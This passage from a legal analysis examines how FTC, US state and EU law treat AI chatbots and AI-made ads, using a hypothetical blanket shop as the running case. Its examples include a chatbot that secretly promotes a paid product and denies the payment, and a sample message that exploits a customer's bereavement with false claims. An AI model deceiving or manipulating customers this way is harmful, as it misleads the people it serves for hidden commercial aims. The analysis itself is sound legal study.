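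It is not settled whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as an endorsement. The FTC's definition includes endorsers that only appear to be a person or an institution, so the lack of a human author is probably no obstacle. Who runs the chatbot matters more, because shoppers will expect a chatbot on the Aldermoor maker's own website to recommend the Aldermoor throw. If the chatbot belongs to a shop that sells twenty brands, they may take its advice as the shop's own judgement, and they would want to know about a payment from one of those brands. The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of Section 5, not a separate law, so the agency would still have to prove deception in each case.

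### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models. The FTC (2026) released a draft policy statement on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until the end of the month. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives a detailed account of the argument, which runs as follows:

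1. AI companies market their systems as tools that give the best answer they can, within technical and resource limits.
2. Users therefore expect a system to pursue the aim they gave it and to try to be accurate.
3. A company that deliberately designs its system to pursue a different aim, without telling users, may be deceiving them.
4. The company can avoid this by disclosing the other aim prominently enough to change what users expect.
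5. Wrong answers that result from technical limits, often called hallucinations, are not deceptive in themselves, though a company may not mislead people about how common they are.

Everything else depends on the claim about marketing. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC supports this claim with examples such as Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The agency also cites a figure that over 90% of users do not fact-check AI output further. That figure is a good reason to worry about steering, but it is weak evidence of what users believe about how a company designed its system, since someone may skip the fact-check because the question was trivial.

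A line in the terms of service would not be enough disclosure, and neither would a single notice that later marketing obscures. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) explains that a disclosure has to be more prominent the further a system departs from what users expect. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) describes disclosures that companies make repeatedly. For a shopping chatbot, this probably means a notice beside each recommendation instead of one on the sign-up page.

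The exception for hallucinations protects an AI company only from the charge that an honest mistake proves a hidden aim. A shop is still liable under the ordinary deception test if its chatbot mistakenly tells a customer that the Aldermoor is pure merino wool. Spencer Fane adds that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks do not concern the FTC either, although both involve steering a model away from what a user asked for.

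### Political aims and sales aims

Most of what the FTC has said publicly about the draft concerns ideology. Its announcement refers to "undisclosed ideological objectives", and Ferguson asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". One of the draft's main examples is a company that trains a model to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts, which is very different from promoting a sponsored blanket.

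The reasoning still covers commercial aims. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes the FTC's draft, which treats a company's motives as irrelevant, whether it is "motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) also reads the proposal as applying to "ideological or other objectives". According to a summary that Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) credits to the FTC, companies would have to disclose any objectives "different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". Selling whichever blanket earns the shop a fee is one such objective.

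The draft's title refers to the suppression of accuracy, a description that fits sales chatbots less well. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots steered people mainly through emphasis and omission rather than false claims. A test for hidden aims would catch this steering, most of which a test of accuracy would miss.

The Federal Register published the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on 7 July. Holland & Knight (2026) still described it as proposed on 19 August, and no final version appears to have followed. The draft is not binding law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out that a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance and calls it "curious" that the FTC asked for comments on one.

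Holland & Knight also sees a "dual approach" in the FTC's recent work on AI. The agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do, but it still pursues companies that make false statements about them. A company that lied about whether payments affect its chatbot's answers would be an obvious target under that approach.

### Objections to the proposal

Many critics object that the FTC would have to decide which answers are true or balanced. Noble and Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". EFF wants the FTC to withdraw the draft and return to its core work of protecting consumers. It filed its objections jointly with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future in *Comments of Public Knowledge,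 Fight for the Future* (2026).

Szóka and colleagues make the free-speech argument in more detail. They argue that developers speak through their models, and that what a model answers is mostly an editorial choice that the First Amendment protects. They cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that it is "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression.

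They also doubt that AI marketing promises much. Encyclopaedia Britannica advertised the "sum of human knowledge" in 1910, and the FTC has never policed encyclopedias for accuracy. In 2004 its chairman declined to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because that would have meant evaluating the news itself. OpenAI's statement that it is "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable" is vaguer than either.

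In the Techdirt article *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) compares the draft with the FTC's failed attempt in 1978 to limit television advertising of sugary food to children. Congress responded to that attempt by reducing the agency's powers. He complains that the FTC hasn't identified "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". He also cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection even though companies sell them for profit.

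The FTC can bring a case under Section 5 even if there are no victims, but it needs evidence of what people expect, which it lacked in the Alaskan crafts case. The draft has a similar gap because the FTC infers users' expectations from marketing slogans. It could have asked users whether they think a company has shaped the answers they get, and whether they would mind.

Some of the FTC's position is uncontroversial. Sayyed (2026), in a partly supportive comment, agrees that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. The comment cites cases over false claims about what AI could do, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

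Szóka and colleagues complain that the FTC's draft scarcely mentions the First Amendment. Arnold & Porter expects the agency to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect, and leaving editorial judgement alone. This reply works well when a company has secretly broken a specific promise, but badly for ideology, because the FTC can't show that a company broke a promise to be unbiased without deciding what an unbiased answer would be.

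Paid recommendations avoid that difficulty. To show that a shop took money to promote the Aldermoor and hid this from shoppers, the FTC would need the contract and the chatbot's instructions, but not a view on which blanket is best. Szóka and colleagues accept that "surreptitious advertising" in a chatbot's product advice may be deceptive, and treat it as the same problem the FTC has long dealt with in search results.

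Their other arguments support the same conclusion. They note that speech cannot count as commercial without an economic motive, which is often missing from political steering and always present in sponsored advice. They also cite a 2021 case in which the court declined to assess the medical claims in a book of diabetes advice in the way the FTC wanted, because the publisher had no commercial interest in the remedies described. A shop that earns a fee on each Aldermoor does have a commercial interest in the product.

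### The claim that Section 5 overrides state laws

The executive order also asked the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Federal law can preempt, or override, state law where the two conflict. The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but the FTC argues that a state law that effectively forces a company to deceive consumers is "impliedly preempted".

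The FTC gives the example of Colorado's AI law, which the state revised in May 2026. According to the FTC, the law could make an AI company liable for discriminatory results when its customers use its system, for instance in hiring or lending. The company might adjust the system's answers to reduce that risk. If it does this quietly while advertising accuracy, the FTC would consider its users deceived, and compliance with Colorado law would be no defense. The revised law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. PPC Land reports that a federal court has ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the original law or any amendment until the state finishes its rulemaking and the court rules on xAI's constitutional challenge.

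The FTC's position on disclosure undermines this argument. If a company can avoid deception by telling users that it adjusts answers to comply with Colorado law, it can obey both laws. The laws would truly conflict only if the state banned the notice or no notice could be clear enough. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might therefore argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purpose of federal law, because it pushes companies into changes that are hard to explain fully. It isn't clear whether the FTC would accept a simple notice that a system's outputs follow anti-discrimination law.

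No court had ruled on the theory when the FTC published the draft. Even if courts accepted it, the theory would be a poor argument against most state laws on AI advertising. A law that requires a label on an AI-made ad gives buyers more information and does not require anyone to mislead them.

### Three chatbots at a blanket shop

Suppose an online shop sells blankets from many makers, and the maker of the Aldermoor throw pays the shop to promote it. A customer asks the shop's chatbot which blanket would suit a cold flat.

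In the simplest case, the chatbot lists the Aldermoor first because of the payment, doesn't say so, and describes every blanket neutrally. The shop is probably breaking the existing rules, since the order implies that the Aldermoor suits the customer best. It could argue that everyone knows retailers put profitable goods in front, as supermarkets do on their shelves. That defense is reasonable for a page headed "Featured" but weaker for an answer to a personal question. The shop could also point out that top placement barely changed people's choices in the book experiments. But a few people gave up their book when they learned of the promotion, so it evidently mattered to them. An "Ad" label beside the Aldermoor would probably satisfy both the existing rules and the proposal, if the payment affected nothing else.

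Now suppose the chatbot marks the Aldermoor "Sponsored" and also argues for it, praising its warmth and warning that the Fenwick is heavy. This is the hardest of the three cases. The label shows that somebody paid, so the ad isn't fully disguised. But the customer may think the maker bought only the top position and the advice is still the shop's own. FTC staff had the same worry about "Sponsored by" on paid articles. If the chatbot warns her about the Fenwick because the maker paid, the label arguably doesn't describe the connection well enough for her to judge its importance.

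A survey could test this by asking shoppers whether the payment affected what the chatbot wrote about the other blankets. If a significant minority of reasonable shoppers said no, the label would be inadequate. The experiments on labels can't settle this, because they mostly measured what people chose, and a shopper who understands that advice is paid for may still find it convincing without being deceived. The proposed statement would probably require more than the one word, because the shop would have to make clear that its chatbot puts selling the Aldermoor ahead of finding the shopper the best blanket.

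The shop's legal risk is greatest if it instructs the chatbot to push the Aldermoor and conceal that it is doing so. The chatbot's answers would then be advertising that passes as impartial advice, which is deceptive under the 2015 policy even if every sentence about the blankets is true. The written instruction would also be excellent evidence that the shop thought customers would care about the sales aim. If the customer asks whether anyone paid for the recommendation and the chatbot answers no, the shop has also made an express false claim. The instruction also closely fits the proposed statement, because it is a deliberate design choice that serves an aim the customer did not request.

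The proposal depends on what the shop has promised. A shop that introduces its chatbot as "your impartial blanket expert" has told customers to expect the best answer, while one that calls it a "sales assistant" has promised much less. But even a human sales assistant in a shop with many brands is not allowed to secretly take a maker's money to recommend that maker's blanket.

Because the shop wrote the instructions, it is liable in all three cases if the answer was likely to mislead the customer. The Aldermoor's maker could be liable too if it paid for undisclosed promotion. The developer of the underlying model is a less likely target, because under the Commission's reasoning in setting aside the Rytr order, it would be liable only if it at least had reason to know what the shop was doing. Arnold & Porter warns that the proposal would create risk for businesses that adapt or deploy somebody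 else's model, even when they can't control many of its features, but a shop can always control whether it asks a chatbot to hide something.

### Ads in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the US, and the test began in February. It showed ads to adults using the free version or Go, a low-priced subscription, but not to users on more expensive plans. The ads were labeled and appeared below ChatGPT's answer when an advertiser had something relevant to the conversation. OpenAI said it would keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics and would not sell users' data to advertisers. It also promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

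If OpenAI keeps that promise, its ads are more like labelled search ads than like any of the blanket shop's chatbots. The model doesn't argue for the sponsored product, so the main legal questions are whether people notice the label and whether the ad itself is true. If OpenAI broke the promise, the FTC would not need its new theory about what users implicitly expect, because the promise is an express claim. This illustrates why Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to check that their public statements match what they designed a model to optimise.

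Researchers could partly test the promise from outside by putting the same few hundred shopping questions to accounts with and without ads, then counting how often each brand appears in the answers. A difference would be suspicious, but finding none would not rule out steering, because OpenAI could use the same model for both kinds of account and have trained it to favor advertisers.

A chatbot company can also have a financial incentive to favor some sellers without running ads. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid it a fee on completed sales. OpenAI described the product results as unsponsored and ranked by relevance. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered the checkout feature that earned OpenAI its fee. OpenAI published this, which helps its legal position, but the results themselves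 did not tell shoppers.

Other companies have made different choices:

- Google runs labelled ads in and around the AI answers in its search engine. In January 2026 the head of its AI laboratory, Demis Hassabis, said it had no plans for ads in the separate Gemini app.
- Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023.
- Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, xAI's chatbot.
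- Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

Musk's plan carries the most legal risk. A paid suggestion inside an answer is harder to distinguish from advice than an ad below the answer, and the FTC has cited xAI's marketing of Grok as "truth-seeking" as an example of the promises AI companies make. Clearly labeling each suggestion would reduce this risk. Anthropic's promise is easy to keep while the company has no advertisers, but it would make any later paid placement very hard to defend unless the company first changed its policy just as publicly.

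Knapp (2026) reported on 31 August that 22 states had joined an FTC lawsuit against Amazon over sponsored ads (*Amazon Disputes FTC Lawsuit Over Sponsored Ads as 'Misguided' and 'Patently False'*). Amazon replied that the FTC misunderstood "how advertisers operate", which suggests that the dispute is at least partly about Amazon's treatment of advertisers rather than shoppers.

Eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

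An earlier state investigation deals directly with advertising. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reported in June that New York had subpoenaed OpenAI for records on advertising, user data and protections for minors. OpenAI said it was cooperating. An investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. However, a subpoena can require a company to hand over training instructions and internal messages about revenue, which would show far more about whether ads influence answers than putting test questions to the chatbot.

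## State laws on AI labels in advertising, and what such labels do

Under Section 5, the blanket shop has to disclose that AI made an ad only if buyers would otherwise assume a person made it and the difference matters to them. A state legislature can require an AI label without proving either point. New York, California and Pennsylvania have done so for some kinds of advertising. Pennsylvania's law covers the most kinds of content, but it applies to far fewer ads than the politicians behind it have suggested, and it does little about AI-written text.

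### Pennsylvania's law

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed the Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Advertising Act on 22 October 2026, and it takes effect on 21 December. The Act covers "synthetic content", meaning images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or significantly modified (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pennsylvania will require labels on misleading AI ads, with $3,000 fines*). Advertisers must disclose the use of AI if this content gives consumers a false perception of the "nature, origin or authenticity" of what is for sale.

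The disclosure required by Pennsylvania's law must tell people that the ad "contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026). It must appear the first time people see or hear the content, in the same medium, and must be very hard to remove where technically feasible. A spoken notice must be loud and slow enough to understand, and an on-screen notice must stay up long enough to read.

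The Act exempts text-only content, as Stanciuc notes, along with parody, satire, criticism and commentary, and anything that is obviously fictional.

The advertiser must include the label, but breaks the law only by omitting it knowingly, recklessly or wilfully. Section 5 is stricter because an honest mistake is no defense. The state attorney general or a district attorney can ask a court to stop the ad or impose a fine of up to $3,000, plus legal costs. PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, says the fine applies to each violation and that courts can also award damages. For a large advertiser, the total fine would depend largely on whether one ad shown a million times counts as one violation or many.

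### How the bill became narrower

Pennsylvania's earlier proposals would have covered the blanket shop's product page. Fortune (2024) reported that a 2024 bill would have required a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" when AI had created written text, images, audio or video. The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry opposed the bill because it wasn't limited to deceptive material and could expose businesses to lawsuits. Senator Nick Pisciottano's bill, which became the 2026 Act, began almost as broadly. According to BillTrack50's summary, the version he introduced in June 2025 made it an unfair trade practice to knowingly or recklessly publish AI-generated content without disclosure, whether or not the content misled anyone.

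The Chamber came to support the bill in May 2026, when it expected a Senate committee to consider an amended version. Riggleman (2026), in *PA Chamber memo*, praised the amendment for narrowing the bill's scope, adding exemptions and leaving enforcement to public prosecutors. The change to enforcement is a large concession, because the original bill would have put unlabelled AI content under Pennsylvania's general consumer-protection law, which lets customers who have lost money sue for up to three times their losses. The narrower bill passed the Senate by 48 to 2 and the House by 163 to 40.

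The Pennsylvania House has also passed a broader proposal, House Bill 95, which would require a disclosure on AI-generated text and images used to sell consumer products, according to MyChesCo's *Pa. House Advances AI Disclosure Bill for Consumer Sales*. The bill went to the Senate in June and is still pending.

### What the politicians said it does

Shapiro announced on Facebook that any ad in the state that uses AI "must make that crystal clear". WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements* (2026) compares this with the law's text, which requires a label only in certain circumstances. Pisciottano told one news outlet that an AI-generated ad on Facebook would need a disclaimer at the bottom, but told WHYY that the law is "specific to AI-generated content that creates a false consumer perception".

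The publicity also differs from the law on text, which the law exempts. *AI Transparency* (2026), published in May by Senator Nick Pisciottano's office, listed text among the things that would need disclosure. A Pennsylvanian who relied on these statements might assume that an unlabelled sales email came from a person, and so be worse informed than if the state had passed no law.

Loeb & Loeb point out that it isn't clear what "false" means. Suppose the shop uses AI to generate a picture of the Aldermoor throw on a sofa, and the picture shows the throw accurately. On a broad reading, the picture needs a label because viewers wrongly think it is a photograph of a real blanket, but on a narrow reading it doesn't, because everything they believe about the blanket is true.

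The narrow reading fits the Act's wording better, since the false perception has to be about the goods rather than the ad. A co-sponsor also described the target as AI content that makes a product "appear better than it is". But an ad that misrepresents a product is generally illegal already, and the new law expressly preserves other legal remedies, so adding the label would not make such an ad lawful. Under the narrow reading, the Act therefore adds almost nothing except a second, smaller penalty. Courts generally try to avoid reading a law that way, which is the best argument for the broad reading.

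The narrow reading also makes labeling awkward for a careful advertiser, because attaching a label required only on misleading ads can look a little like admitting that the ad misleads.

### Three texts for the same blanket

The table shows how the Pennsylvania law applies to three texts that an LLM might write for the Aldermoor throw, which in this version of the example is made in a factory.

| AI-written text | Label needed in a plain-text email? | Label needed if an AI-made video uses it? | Lawful under FTC rules? |
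|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm throw in 70% wool and 30% acrylic" (true) | No | Only on the broad reading | Yes |
| "I gave one to my mother and she won't give it back" (invented customer) | No | Unclear | No |
| "Handmade by our family" (false) | No | Yes | No |

The true description is the easiest case, because even if an LLM improved the rhythm of the sentence, no reader gets a false idea of the blanket.

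The Pennsylvania test is hardest to apply to the invented customer, because the main false belief is that the customer exists, while the Act covers beliefs about the goods. A prosecutor could argue that the story also misleads people about the blanket's quality, and so about its "nature". The FTC's review rule fits far better because it directly bans testimonials from people who don't exist. An AI-origin label wouldn't fix the problem, because a shopper who sees one may reasonably think that a real customer used AI to tidy up her grammar.

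"Handmade by our family" is a false claim about the blanket's origin, one of the three things the Act names, yet it needs a label in a video but not in an email. If the family did weave the blanket, the email would be honest whoever wrote it. Some buyers might be sad that the family used software to describe its work, but they would still get a handmade blanket.

An ordinary product page usually combines text with a photograph, so it falls between the email and the video. The exemption could cover any ad in which only the text is AI-made, or only ads that consist entirely of text. The second reading seems more likely, because the Act includes text in its definition of synthetic content, which would be nearly pointless if AI text were always exempt. Under that reading, the false family claim would need a label on a page with a real photo of the blanket, but not in a text-only email.

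### New York and California

The New York and California laws apply to AI-generated people. New York's governor signed its law on 11 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it took effect in June 2026. It requires advertisers to disclose AI-created "synthetic performers" (PYMNTS, *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law Raises Compliance Stakes for Advertisers*, 2026), which the statute defines as digital creations meant to look like a human performer but not recognisable as any real one. The law applies to whoever produces the ad and actually knows that the performer is synthetic. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

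California followed in September 2026 with a law backed by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Ads shown in the state must disclose any AI-generated actors, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*.

Neither law covers plain text. New York's definition of a synthetic performer requires a visual or audiovisual performance, and the statute also exempts audio ads, so an invented customer quoted in an email falls outside it. If the shop showed that customer as an AI-generated woman in a video ad, it would have to disclose in New York that she was a synthetic performer, but not that her testimonial was invented.

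These laws can apply even when buyers believe nothing false about the product. An ad in which an AI-generated model holds up an accurately described blanket needs a label in New York but probably not in Pennsylvania. The union's support suggests one reason for the difference, since actors lose work to synthetic performers whether or not buyers are misled.

### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

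Other state laws cover conversations, including typed ones, so they are more relevant to the blanket shop's chatbot than to its ads. Three of them set quite different tests.

- **California (2019).** A company may not use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the conversation and so encourage a sale. A clear disclosure that it is a bot avoids liability. A shop that merely forgets to mention that its assistant is software, and tells no lies about its blankets, probably doesn't break this law.
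- **Utah (2024, amended in 2025).** A business that uses generative AI with consumers must admit it if the customer clearly asks. Members of regulated occupations have to disclose it without being asked in some high-risk conversations. The law also rules out blaming the software, so a shop can't defend a false claim about wool by pointing out that the AI made it.
- **Maine (2025).** A business may not use a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is a person, unless it clearly tells them otherwise. Nobody has to ask, and the business doesn't have to intend any deception.

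Suppose a shop that sells blankets names its chatbot Nora and gives it a photograph of a woman. Maine requires the shop to tell customers from the start that Nora is a chatbot, while Utah lets it wait until a customer asks. In California, whether the shop must tell them depends largely on what the chatbot says about the blankets and why the shop used the photograph.

None of these notices discloses that a manufacturer paid Nora to recommend its blanket. A customer who reads "I'm an AI assistant" may trust the advice more because they assume a machine earns no commission.

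### The objection to compulsory labels

Businesses object that a broad labelling law would burden much ordinary, truthful advertising. A shop that uses an LLM to shorten a sentence would need the same notice as one that uses it to invent a factory tour. If nearly every ad has a label, people will stop reading the labels, which will still take up space in short ads.

Laws requiring AI labels can also be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, used this argument against a Pennsylvania privacy bill that would require companies to assess the risks of their data processing. It cited a 2024 appeals court ruling against forcing companies to disclose "highly subjective opinions" about harm. The argument is weaker against AI-origin labels, because whether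 a program generated a picture is a matter of fact that the advertiser usually knows.

The Supreme Court set the main test for compelled commercial disclosures in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that a state may require an advertiser to add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. If a disclosure law does not qualify for this test, a court will usually apply the stricter *Central Hudson* (1980) test for restrictions on commercial speech. Under that test, the government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.

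*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the easier test somewhat harder to pass. The Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required unlicensed pregnancy centers to post a notice saying they were unlicensed, in as many as 13 languages. The Court found that the state hadn't shown the harm it wanted to prevent was more than hypothetical, and that the notice could drown out a short advertisement.

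The closest comparison is probably an older case about milk. Vermont required labels on dairy products from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone, although federal regulators had found no meaningful difference in the milk. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), a federal appeals court blocked the law because consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough reason to compel even a true statement. An accurate product description is similar, since it gives the buyer the same information whether a person or an AI wrote it. In 2014, however, another appeals court upheld country-of-origin labels on meat and accepted that a government interest other than preventing deception could justify requiring a label.

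Pennsylvania's Act is safest on the narrow reading, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. The Act becomes easier to challenge as its reading gets closer to what Shapiro described. A state that wanted to require labels on every AI-assisted ad would need evidence that leaving them off misleads people, and a survey showing that people would like to know might not be enough. New York's law has a somewhat better factual basis, because viewers can easily mistake a synthetic person for a real one. Its supporters would still have to explain why that mistake matters to someone buying a product such as a blanket.

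### What a label did to picture ads

*The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, by Hyesoo Lee and colleagues at New York University and Emory University, reports the experiment on labelled ads that NYU Stern publicised. It tested images rather than written copy, comparing ads made by human experts, human ads modified by AI, and ads made entirely by AI. In the field, the fully AI-made ads got up to 19% more clicks per view than the human ones. The modified ads did no better than the originals, perhaps because the AI had to work within an existing design.

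Disclosing the AI's involvement cut clicks by 31.5%. That drop is measured against an AI ad without the disclosure, while the 19% is measured against a human-made ad, so the two percentages can't simply be subtracted.

If a human-made picture in a hypothetical ad gets 100 clicks from 10,000 views, an AI-made one that does 19% better gets 119. A label that removes 31.5% of those clicks leaves about 82, which is 18% fewer than the human-made picture got. The AI-made picture would have to get 46% more clicks than the human-made one without the label to match it with the label.

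This probably overstates most advertisers' lasting losses. "Up to 19%" is the best case, and a penalty measured while labels are rare may shrink as they become common. People also decide whether to click within a second or two, so an unfamiliar notice can put them off before they have thought about what it means.

### Labels on text

The results for text are milder. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline had people rate advertising copy and campaign messages written by professionals, by GPT-4, or by both together. When people didn't know who had written the text, they rated the AI's work at least as highly as the professionals'. Telling them that a person had written it raised its ratings, while telling them that AI had written it barely lowered them. If the same is true of shoppers, a shop that truthfully advertises its copy as human-written may gain more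 than its competitor loses by disclosing that it used AI.

A label can also leave the persuasive effect of a text unchanged. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments for public policies. Some people were told that an AI had written the argument, some that a human expert had, and some nothing about who wrote it. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, even though most people believed the labels. People may judge an argument mostly by its reasons, whoever wrote it. Shoppers may likewise judge an ad for a blanket mostly by facts such as its 70% wool content.

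*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. An AI label made people rate news headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling headlines as false. The AI label had this effect whether the headlines were true or false, and whether people or AI had written them.

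None of these experiments measured purchases. The nearest evidence comes from the early AI sales experiment, in which a financial company's chatbot phoned more than 6,200 customers about loans. Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as well as proficient human staff, but disclosure cut purchase rates by over 79%. This result may not carry over to written advertising, because customers told at the start of a call that they are talking to a machine can hang up before hearing the offer, while readers have usually read part of a product description before they notice the small print beneath it.

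### What the wording tells people

Altay and Gilardi attributed most of the distrust to readers' assumption that "AI-generated" meant software had written the whole headline without human supervision. A newspaper that used the label when AI had only shortened a headline would therefore lose readers' trust over something it hadn't done.

The sentence Pennsylvania requires can lead to the same mistake. "Modified or generated" covers both a photograph with an AI-extended background and a picture of a blanket that was never made. Readers can't tell which they are seeing, and the advertiser who only extended a background has good reason to resent that. The Act doesn't appear to forbid adding a more exact explanation that would help buyers know what to check, such as "AI made this picture. The pattern on your blanket may differ."

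Another experiment suggests that Pennsylvania's required notice also fails to serve the law's stated purpose. In *What Label Should Be Applied to Content Produced by Generative AI?*, Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked people in five countries which kinds of content various terms described. People connected "AI generated" with how something was made, whether or not it was misleading, and "manipulated" and "deepfake" with content meant to mislead. Pennsylvania requires a label because an ad creates a false belief, but the prescribed wording describes only how the content was made. A viewer who reads the notice on an ad for a "handmade" blanket therefore has little reason to suspect that the blanket isn't handmade.

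### The incentive to stay silent

An advertiser who isn't sure whether an ad needs an AI label can lose more revenue by adding one than it would pay in a fine for leaving it off. Suppose a shop's AI-made picture ad gets a million views with a 3% click-through rate, and 2% of those who click buy an $80 blanket. If a label cuts clicks by 31.5%, the shop loses about 9,450 visits and 189 sales, worth just over $15,000 in revenue. The maximum fine for one violation in Pennsylvania is $3,000, and the shop pays it only if a prosecutor notices the ad, decides to sue and wins. Legal costs or a fine for every version of the ad could exceed the lost revenue, but a seller with a good lawyer may well take that risk if the law is vague.

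Voluntary labelling has the same problem, without even the small fine to encourage it. A shop that labels its AI-generated images loses clicks to a competitor that uses the same image generator and doesn't disclose it. The competitor risks very little by staying silent. Falsely denying that it used AI would be riskier, because the FTC would treat the denial as an express claim and buyers react badly if they find out.

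Whether buyers lose anything from that silence depends on why the labels put them off. Some may sensibly reason that an AI picture of a blanket isn't evidence of what the blanket looks like. If the label protects these buyers, it should reduce clicks much more on ads with inaccurate pictures than on ads with accurate ones, and returns should fall. Others may dislike AI because it replaces photographers, or think it looks shoddy, and they would react about the same however accurate the picture was.

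The 31.5% figure combines these reasons. The headline and loan experiments both suggest general distrust, the latter because customers who turned the chatbot down were refusing the same loans that others accepted from it. But none of these experiments used product pictures, where the sensible reason for caution is strongest. A trial could separate the explanations by randomly labelling accurate and inaccurate product pictures, then following buyers until the return period ended.

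A dislike of AI can still count in law, because the FTC doesn't have to decide whether a preference is reasonable. A large drop in clicks is therefore some evidence that AI origin is material to people looking at picture ads. That drop gives advertisers a reason to hide their use of AI, but it also strengthens the case that hiding it is deceptive. The FTC would still have to show that viewers assumed a person had made the picture, and that whether a person or AI made it affected their decision about the product, not just about the ad. It would have much less evidence for written copy, because the experiments on labelled text found little or no loss of persuasion.

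## EU and UK law on AI-written selling

A shop in the EU has to make sure customers know that its chatbot is an AI, but it rarely has to reveal that an AI wrote its product pages. The EU's rules on AI labels are new and fairly narrow. An older and much broader law on unfair selling covers most problems with sales messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The UK has its own version of that law, and the UK regulator can fine companies without going to court.

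Suppose an online shop sells blankets from twenty makers. Its chatbot is an LLM called Nora, with an AI-generated photograph of a woman. Nora sends this message to Marta, a customer in Austria:

> Hi Marta, you told me you've been sleeping badly since your husband died. I looked through all twenty of our brands, and the Aldermoor throw is the best match for you. It's pure merino wool, and our customers sleep better under it. I have one at home myself! I can hold it at €80 until midnight. Shall I?

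The Aldermoor is still 70% wool and 30% acrylic. Its maker pays the shop to promote it, no customer has ever mentioned sleep, and the price is €80 every day. Marta told Nora about her husband a month ago, while asking about a delivery. No employee read the message before it went out.

### Misleading actions and omissions

The EU's general law on selling to consumers is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)*, which each member state has written into its national law. A seller commits a misleading action by giving false information, or by deceiving the average consumer in some other way, "even if the information is factually correct". The deception must concern a subject the UCPD lists and be likely to lead the consumer to take a "transactional decision", such as buying or keeping a product, that they would not otherwise have taken.

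"Pure merino wool" is a false statement about composition, which is on the list. The list also includes the existence of a price advantage, which covers the offer to hold the throw at €80. A payment influenced the choice described as "Best match for you", so that phrase is misleading about "the motives for the commercial practice and the nature of the sales process", which are also listed. "I have one at home myself" arguably misleads Marta about another listed subject, the nature of the trader's agent.

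A transactional decision can come before a purchase. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU Court of Justice held that this includes the decision to enter a shop. Clicking on an ad to reach a product page is a close online equivalent, so a misleading ad could break the law by getting people to click, even if nobody bought anything.

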